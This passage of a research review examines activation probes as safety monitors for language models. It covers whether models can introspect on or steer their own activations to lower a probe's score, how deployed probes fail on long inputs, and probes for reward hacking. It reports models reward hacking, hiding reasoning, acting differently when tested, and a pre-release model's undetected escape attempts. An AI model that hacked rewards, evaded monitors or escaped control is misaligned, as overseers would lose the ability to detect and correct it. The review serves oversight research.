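In the training experiments, developers changed the signal by changing a model's weights. A deployed model's weights are usually fixed, but its activations still depend on everything in its context. If a model could use that dependence to lower a probe's score, a gate could fail even without any training on the signal.

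To do this deliberately, a model would need four abilities:

- reporting an internal state
- changing that state when asked
- knowing which state a monitor reads
- making the change unprompted, while still performing its task

Some models can report artificial changes to their activations, though unreliably, and most can strengthen their internal representation of a named concept when asked. When researchers showed models a score computed from the models' activations, a few models shifted the score slightly. None of these experiments showed a model altering a monitored state without being asked.

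### Reporting an internal state

A model's statements about itself are hard to check, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts and it can imitate them. In the Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by creating the internal state artificially. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey added the resulting vector to the model's activations at one layer, a technique called concept injection. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

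A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before writing the concept word. The last condition was needed because a model that had already written the word could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3%.

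Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes by asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The same injections produced no extra yeses. The model also still succeeded in 18% of trials when the prompt let it discuss a concept of its choice after answering no. This is evidence against the explanation that the injection pushes the model towards writing the injected word and it says yes only as a way to do so.

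The explanation in the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

In another test, Lindsey replaced a model's answer with a random word and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the matching concept into the activations before the word, Opus 4.1 more often claimed the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. The model's report of its intent therefore depended partly on earlier activations, and changing those activations could make the report wrong.

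Researchers have since repeated concept injection on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates with no false positives in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, across several wordings of the question. To test whether injections were detected only because they pushed the activations along a single "yes" direction, the researchers injected the difference between two concepts and then its opposite. If a single direction explained detection, at most one of the two injections could trigger it. Both did in 23.3% of pairs drawn from the concepts that Gemma detected most often.

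Models' ability to detect injections depends on their training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect something in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was an injection. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below the false positive rate (FPR) after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8 points above it after DPO. Suppressing Gemma's trained tendency to refuse raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its FPR from 0% to 7.3%. A low measured detection rate may therefore understate what a model can do, and a routine change in post-training could raise that rate.

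Results also vary with the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised it for Qwen-32B. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) controlled more strictly for a bias towards answering yes and still found some detection, but this too depended strongly on the prompt. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could not detect the length of its own reasoning.

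It is also unclear whether this is self-knowledge. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises evidence that models detect an intervention far more reliably than they identify it, and that they cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a manipulation of their input. The models may just be detecting that something is abnormal. That would help little with evading a probe, because evasion requires changing one particular direction among thousands.

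### Changing a state when asked

Lindsey also asked Claude models to copy a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In every model, the activations moved towards that word's concept vector, and moved further than when the model was told not to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, extended this test to 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. Nearly all could strengthen a concept in their activations on request, and most could set it to four different strengths in roughly the right order. They controlled timing less precisely, and did best when asked to think about the concept at the end of a sentence. No model could confine the change to a particular layer.

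Kowalski and colleagues combined six such measures into a score from 0 to 1. Models scored between 0.06 and 0.54, and the small, fairly old Llama-3.1-8B scored highest. In most model families, newer models scored lower, but the score tended to rise during a single model's training. In two Olmo models, it rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pre-training to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage explicitly trained the models to control their activations.

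Kowalski and colleagues report that, on simple tasks, instructing models to control their internal states also made several kinds of activation monitor less reliable. The experiments used harmless concepts such as bread, and deception may be harder to control because its representation may be more spread out. The instruction also appeared in the transcript, where a text monitor would have caught it.

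### Learning from a monitor's score

Naming a concept in the prompt tells the model what to change. In neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience, people see a score computed from their brain activity and learn to change it by trial and error. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) adapted this method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

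The researchers took sentences about moral and immoral behaviour and averaged the model's activations over each sentence to get a vector h. They chose a direction w and labelled a sentence 1 if w·h was above the median and 0 otherwise. Each prompt contained up to 256 labelled sentences. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence, write a sentence that would get a given label, or shift its activations towards a label while processing a sentence the researchers had chosen.

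The models' predictions improved with more examples. They were best for a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse for directions with no clear meaning. They were also much less accurate than those of a linear classifier with access to all the activations, so the models could report only some of the information in their activations.

To measure control, Ji-An and colleagues compared the average value of w·h when the model aimed for label 1 and label 0:

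d = (mean for label 1 − mean for label 0) / s,

where s is the standard deviation within each group. If d is 1 and the values are normally distributed, a random attempt at label 1 scores higher than a random attempt at label 0 about 76% of the time. The researchers swapped the labels in half the runs, so that a reaction to the digits themselves would cancel out. Models could control some directions in both tasks, but the effect was much smaller when they couldn't choose the sentence. They could aim at only a limited set of directions, which the researchers estimate spans between 32 and 128 dimensions.

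The labels may have made the task too easy. If the sentences labelled 1 are all about kindness, any reader without access to the activations can guess that another sentence about kindness will get a 1. Lindsey adds that even with a fixed sentence, the activations might shift because the model was preparing to write something similar to the examples.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control their internal states without being shown examples. Four models had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns, seeing only a score from 0 to 100 after each turn. In some sessions the score rose with a probe's output, in others it fell as the output rose, and in others it was random. The probe's output drifted upwards in all three cases. A few comparisons showed statistically significant control, but the effects were small and inconsistent across models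 and datasets.

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier success could be explained by skill at guessing which sentences would move a score. A model wrote sentences to raise or lower a score computed from either its own activations or another model's. If access to its own activations helped, it should have moved its own score more than an equally skilled outside model could. By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where 100 points covers nearly the whole normal range. But they moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so the experiment gave no evidence that they had used their own activations to choose sentences.

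The researchers then fixed the sentence for ten models. To cancel out any drift, they computed

(real − random feedback, when raising) − (real − random feedback, when lowering).

Suppose a score ends at 70 with real feedback and 65 with random feedback when the model is trying to raise it, and at 66 and 62 when it is trying to lower it. Real feedback raised the score by 5 points in the first case and 4 in the second, so the control effect is the difference, 1 point. By turn 30, the effect was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. In the other seven models, it was within 0.2 points of zero.

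This seems to be a different ability from strengthening a named concept. Qwen3.6-27B scored only 0.14 on the benchmark of Kowalski and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest on that benchmark but was one of the models in which Aoki and colleagues found no reliable control.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested models against real safety monitors, including probes for deception and truthfulness, using sentences the monitors already flagged. On average across the six monitors, none of the eight models lowered the score as instructed. Qwen3.5-27B showed an effect of about one point, which came from raising the score. A shift of that size changes a gate's decision only for cases within a point of the threshold, and here it would have triggered more checks. Letting models reason first produced no lasting effect.

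Telling the models which state the monitor measured didn't help, and three of them did slightly worse. Knowing which state a monitor measures is therefore not enough for a model to change that state. None of these experiments tested whether a model could work out what a hidden monitor measures without seeing its scores, which a deployed gate would normally keep private.

A larger problem for a gate was that the monitors' scores drifted by tens of points as the same sentence was repeated, whether the feedback was real or random. A threshold set on short conversations could therefore fail in long ones, even if the model made no attempt to control its scores.

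### Unprompted control during a task

A model that hid its misbehaviour would also have to keep doing its task. Kowalski and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B to think about a named concept while factoring polynomials that ranged from easy (96% accuracy) to very hard (11%). The concept stayed stronger than normal in the model's internal states at most difficulty levels, though the effect shrank as the problems got harder and might have been zero on the hardest ones. Accuracy was no lower than without the instruction, so this kind of control need not interfere with other work.

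But the prompt asked for the change. Lindsey's reward prompts are slightly closer to unprompted control because they offered an incentive instead of giving an order, but they still named the concept. A proper test would give a model a reason to misbehave and mention that a probe was running, without saying anything about changing activations. Researchers could then compare the probe's scores with those from runs that didn't mention the probe. They would also need to check that the misbehaviour continued, since a lower score might just mean the model had behaved better.

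All these experiments measured directions or patterns in the activations, so they provide no direct evidence about whether a model can control its token entropy or layer agreement. They also kept the weights fixed. Training against a probe can produce much larger shifts, as the experiments with gradients showed.

### Stated confidence during a solution

A gate can also rely on the confidence a model states in its output. The model can change this signal just by writing a different number, so it doesn't need control over its activations. Even when the model isn't trying to mislead, its stated confidence can be a poor guide to errors.

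*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. After each step, the model stated its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was correct. Theron collected 15,200 attempts, kept the problems that a model solved only some of the time, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first error in each failed derivation. A manual check of 30 solutions identified the same step as Claude in 28 of them.

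This left 2,017 solutions with an error. At the first wrong step, average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence separated sound steps from unsound ones with an AUROC of only 0.500 to 0.561. In Llama-3.1-8B, confidence that everything so far was correct fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of first errors, but similar drops also occurred at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. In the other three models, confidence fell this much at no more than 1.6% of first errors.

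Theron then tested whether the models would respond to doubt from outside. Theron cut solutions off just after a step, replaced the stated confidence with another number, and let the model continue, producing 27,568 continuations in total. The table compares inserting 95% with inserting 10%, without an added instruction to recheck the work.

| Model | Right answers after a wrong step, 95% → 10% | Right answers after a correct step, 95% → 10% | Break-even precision |
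|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 44.6% |

Doubt helped every model recover from errors but also made them all abandon some correct work. Telling the models to recheck whenever confidence was below 50% raised the recovery rate further, to 38.5% in Phi-4, but in Llama it increased the loss on correct steps from 13 points to nearly 23.

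The last column gives the share of alarms that must be genuine for inserting doubt to help on balance. It is calculated the same way as Vasudev and colleagues' break-even failure rate. For Llama, which gained 10.2 points on wrong steps and lost 13.0 on correct ones, the share is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%.

A gate could insert doubt whenever Llama's stated confidence falls by at least 10 points. If 100 of 1,000 steps were first errors, the gate would flag about 9 of them and 37 of the 900 correct steps, so only 19% of its alarms would be genuine. Each insertion of doubt would lower the chance of a right answer by about 9 percentage points on average. Inserting doubt can work, but stated confidence is too poor a trigger for it.

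A probe or an entropy gate might choose the moments better, but Theron didn't compare stated confidence with token probabilities or activations. It is therefore unclear whether the models had no internal sign of the error or had one that their stated confidence didn't reflect. The experiment also excluded larger models and models trained for long reasoning, and Phi-4's results come from only 25 problems.

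How the question is asked may also matter. Li and colleagues found that P(True), which comes from a separate question about an action, was a better guide to when to intervene than the agent's stated confidence. Reported belief also detected deception well in several of the tests by Asad and colleagues. A next experiment could be to show each model its own unfinished solution in a fresh context, without the earlier confidence ratings, and ask whether the last step is correct.

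Any replacement trigger would also need a low false positive rate at every step, since false alarms add up over the steps of a solution as they do over an agent's turns.

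## Reports from deployed monitors and production training

False alarms matter even more in a deployed system, where a monitor checks every user's requests and nearly all of them are harmless. Most published accounts of deployed probes are about people trying to misuse a model. They show how well a probe works at scale when the model stays the same, but give much less evidence about what happens when training rewards the model for getting a better reading from the probe.

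### The cascade in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google used the findings when it added probes to the versions of Gemini that the public uses. The researchers recommend a cascade with two thresholds. With s for the probe's score, the verdict is

- harmless, if s ≤ τ₁
- whatever a larger language model decides, if τ₁ < s < τ₂
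- harmful, if s ≥ τ₂.

The simplest version defers to the larger model whenever the score lies within a fixed distance of a single cut-off. Choosing the upper and lower thresholds of this range separately works better, because the researchers' error measure counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack.

A probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that classifies the same prompts. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to a second copy of Flash, its error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers put the cost of a cascade that beats Flash at roughly one fiftieth of Flash's. (If the deferred prompts were of average length, deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash. Either they were much shorter than average or the two figures describe different thresholds.)

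The saving is better established than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars are wide and overlap at most settings. The paper also ranks one of its probes above all the language models, although that probe has a higher weighted error (2.50%) than Flash (2.04%) in its results.

A cascade can correct only the cases that reach its second stage. If 5% of attacks score below τ₁, the cascade misses at least 5% of attacks, no matter how good the larger model is. It works well when the probe's mistakes fall near the threshold, but it doesn't correct confident mistakes.

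### Why long inputs defeated the first probes

Probes made confident mistakes of this kind on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on inputs close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, with attacks hidden among computer code. The table compares several ways of combining the scores of individual tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
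|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Weighted average, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The plain average fails because harmless text dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and the 899,900 tokens around it score −1 each. The average is −0.9993, compared with −1 without the request. This failure involved no training or evasion. A developer who tested the same probe only on short prompts would have had no warning, because it missed just 14% of short attacks.

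The third design avoids the dilution by looking at ten tokens at a time. For the window that ends at token t, it computes

v̄(t) = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ,

where vⱼ is the harm score of token j, αⱼ is the weight that the probe gives it, and both sums run over the ten tokens. The probe's score for the whole input is the highest v̄(t). In the example above, any window inside the harmful request would score 5.

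Taking a maximum creates a different problem, because every window adds another chance of a false alarm. With 900,000 independent windows and a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm in each, 59% of harmless inputs would trigger the probe. Real windows overlap, so the figure would be lower, but the same effect explains why the probe that relied on single tokens flagged 44% of long harmless inputs.

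Training on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times the resources. These changes solved the problem with long inputs, but attackers who adapted to the defence still often succeeded.

The search for better probes also put optimisation pressure on the detector's own scores. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The designs improved less on the final test data than their validation scores had suggested. The researchers think part of the early progress came from selecting lucky random seeds, which is regressional Goodhart applied to the probe rather than the model. A developer who picks the best of many probes should therefore expect it to do somewhat worse in use than its validation score suggests.

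### A probe that follows the whole conversation

The Gemini study covers only what users send, but a November 2026 probe from the AI company Reflection AI also covers what the model does. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained the probe on activations from the company's own model, Beam, as it processed long conversations between users and AI agents. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates its score at every token.

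The researchers split each conversation into chunks of one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. They trained the probe on about a million of these chunks. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in their validation data, or 1% in a stricter version. One of the monitors they compared it with was Kimi K3, an open language model that read the text of each chunk.

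| Monitor and setting | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 5% | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3, 5% | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| Probe, 1% | 65.0% | 1.6% | 80.2% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K3, 1% | 27.7% | 0.9% | 64.9% | 1.2% |

The paper's main comparison is 93.1% against 72.7%. At the setting used for those figures, the two monitors were almost equally good at identifying harmful conversations. The probe was better at locating the harm, but it also flagged more harmless chunks. At the stricter setting, the probe was clearly better at both tasks.

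Locating the harmful part of a conversation matters for a gate that has to stop harmful help and let a refusal through. How well probes do this depends heavily on their training labels. When the researchers trained otherwise identical probes with one label per conversation, the probes were slightly better at identifying harmful conversations but much worse at identifying harmful chunks.

Even the probe with chunk labels was often late. Across 2,828 harmful conversations, its first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 10%, during it in 56% and after it in 28%. It raised no alarm in the remaining 6%. A gate built on this probe would therefore not have prevented the first harmful step in about a third of these conversations.

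All of these rates depend on labels from a language model judge. The judge worked through a fixed set of policy questions for each chunk and labeled it only if every plausible set of answers led to the same verdict. The researchers left the other chunks out of the evaluation, which makes the labels cleaner but removes many of the borderline cases that a deployed monitor has to decide. The judge also made mistakes. Within harmful conversations, the researchers read chunks that the probe had flagged but the judge had labeled harmless, and many seemed harmful to them. The probe's actual false positive rate may therefore be lower than the table suggests.

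### How the error rates change with the traffic

Alfano and colleagues report the results separately for conversations from deployment and for conversations that they generated with an automated attacker.

| Source and setting | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, 1% | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| Deployment, 1% | 72.7% | 1.3% |
| Generated, 5% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
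| Deployment, 5% | 92.5% | 6.9% |

At the strict setting, the probe missed 27% of the harmful deployment conversations and 8% of the generated ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, as in the earlier examples. At the rates measured in deployment, the strict setting catches 73 of them and raises 131 false alarms. The looser setting catches about 20 more and raises 555 more false alarms. By the earlier rule, loosening the threshold is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least 29 times as bad as an intervention.

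The false positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the looser setting flagged 0.56%, about a tenth of its rate on the main test set. A false positive rate taken from difficult test conversations would therefore overstate how often the gate interrupts programmers, while using coding sessions would understate the interruptions security researchers face.

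With 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed Beam's text generation by only 4.8% when it shared Beam's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own processor. Unlike the Gemini cascade, the probe had no second stage. Adding one might still be useful, because the text monitors did better than the probe on short, isolated requests at low false positive rates.

### What a fixed model cannot show

Both studies monitored a fixed model, so only the users could adapt, by changing what they wrote. Neither Gemini nor Beam was rewarded for a lower probe score.

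Alfano and colleagues tested the probe on recorded attacks that had already got past Beam's other safeguards. The share of all attempts that succeeded without raising an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the automated attacker had never received feedback from the probe. In 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful task, at least one successful attack still went unflagged, and an attacker with feedback could concentrate on those tasks. Similarly, in the lie-detector experiments, a detector's TPR on the lies in a dataset was a poor predictor of its TPR on the lies that training later produced.

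Neither study shows whether a probe would still work after further training of the model it monitors. Reflection AI's probe works with one model, so it would need at least recalibration for each new version of Beam. Before replacing the old probe, the company could run it on the new model, first with old labelled conversations and then with new ones. A drop in accuracy on the old conversations would show that the activations had shifted. A drop only on the new ones would suggest that the misuse, or the model's response to it, had changed.

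This will soon matter in practice, because Alfano and colleagues want to use probes during training, possibly as a training signal. They leave open whether a probe would be robust to evasion by the model, particularly if training optimises the probe's score.

### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking is misconduct in which the model itself earns a reward through a shortcut that doesn't do what the developer wanted, such as exploiting a bug in a scoring program. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) across three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and three benchmarks for AI agents.

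Goodfire found an internal signal for this behaviour by comparing activations on simple, artificial examples of code. The direction is

w = (average activation on one group of examples) − (average activation on the other),

and the strength of the signal in an activation vector x is w·x. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a machine-learning system that hid information in images in order to cheat.

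These texts support the claim that the direction is related to cheating. They also suggest that a probe could raise false alarms on text that only discusses cheating. For example, an agent that reviews other agents' code for cheating could activate the signal repeatedly without doing anything wrong. Testing a probe on such harmless cases would help show whether it detects cheating itself or only the topic.

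The hacking rate of 50% to 96% depends on what counts as a hack. Goodfire describes models that recognise they are being evaluated, reason about hidden tests, or copy solutions word for word from memory despite instructions to solve the problem themselves. Copying is clearly a shortcut, and a program can check for it by comparing the answer with the published solution. But a model may notice that it is being tested and still solve the problem honestly. If the labels count every such case as a hack, the rate overstates cheating.

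Labels matter even more for Goodfire's other main finding, that the probes caught cases that monitors of the written reasoning missed. When a probe flags a rollout that a text monitor passes, the probe has either found a hidden hack or raised a false alarm. Telling which requires a third source of evidence, such as a comparison with known solutions, a log of the files the agent opened, or a careful human reading. The artificial code examples are a reasonable way to find a direction, but they don't provide labels for real rollouts.

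Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells an interpretability product called Silico, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Goodfire has held talks with OpenAI about a possible acquisition or partnership. Finding that hacking is common and that a probe catches what other monitors miss helps its business. An independent replication would therefore be useful, and other researchers can attempt one because the three models are open.

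If hacking really is this common, a gate saves little compared with checking every rollout. Suppose three quarters of rollouts contain a hack, and a probe flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Then 98% of its alarms are correct, but it interrupts 61% of all rollouts. If better training cuts hacking to 1% of rollouts, only 14% of the same probe's alarms are correct. A threshold chosen to balance missed hacks against unnecessary checks at the old rate would no longer be justified.

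Goodfire suggests two uses for the alarms during training, which differ in how strongly they push the model to evade the probe. The first is to pause a run when a hack is in progress. If a paused run earns no reward, training favors hacks that the probe misses, just as it would if the probe's score were penalized. The second is to find and repair the faulty tasks that make hacking possible. A repaired task no longer rewards the hack, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. Tasks where the probe misses every hack stay unrepaired, so some pressure to evade the probe remains, but it acts much more slowly.

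### Accidental pressure on written reasoning

Developers can also train against a monitored signal by mistake. Suppose they penalise a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally apply the penalty to its written reasoning as well as its actions. The model may then take fewer shortcuts or only stop mentioning them, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would show an improvement either way. Alfano and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that written reasoning can become a less reliable signal when training optimises against the monitor.

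That warning applies to probes only by analogy. A model can take a shortcut without describing it, so it may be able to avoid the penalty by leaving out one sentence. But it can't simply leave out the activations a probe reads if the shortcut's computation depends on them.

How far the analogy holds depends on how training affects the signal. A penalty on the text affects the activations only indirectly, unlike training that passes gradients through a probe. The closest parallel is a reward from a frozen copy.

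After such an accident, a developer could run a shortcut probe on cases where the model took a shortcut without mentioning it. If the probe still flagged these shortcuts, the penalty would have changed what the model wrote but left the internal signal intact. If the probe missed them, the penalty might have damaged a monitor that nobody was training against. The developer would need a probe trained before the accident and a way to find unmentioned shortcuts without using it.

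### Why the demand for activation monitors is growing

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argued that models' written reasoning is valuable to monitor but fragile. By late 2026, new models had provided some evidence of that fragility. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than expected by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release.

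One such property is that a model needs to write its reasoning down, where a monitor can read it, to solve a hard problem. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without writing out any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models that AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

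AISI also asked models to leave specific things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test measured whether they could do this, but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

Monitors that read only actions did worse too. In the most weakly protected simulated environment, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

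In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic argues that two developments make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs such tools to investigate incidents, which often involves finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

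Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description, rewarding the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported this reading.

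That finding also complicates the evidence for monitors, because error rates measured in a test may not apply afterwards if the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. AISI found that some models sometimes changed their performance depending on whether a monitor was present, according to 凤凰网科技. A developer can reduce the problem by measuring the probe on real traffic, as Reflection AI did with its deployment conversations.

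None of this shows that activation monitors are ready to replace monitors that read a model's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitor as a second AI agent that reviews the first one's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Activation probes are becoming more important partly because written reasoning is becoming a weaker signal, which is not evidence that the probes are reliable. It does make accidental training pressure on probes more serious, because a developer whose model no longer writes down its reasoning has fewer other ways to notice that a probe has failed.
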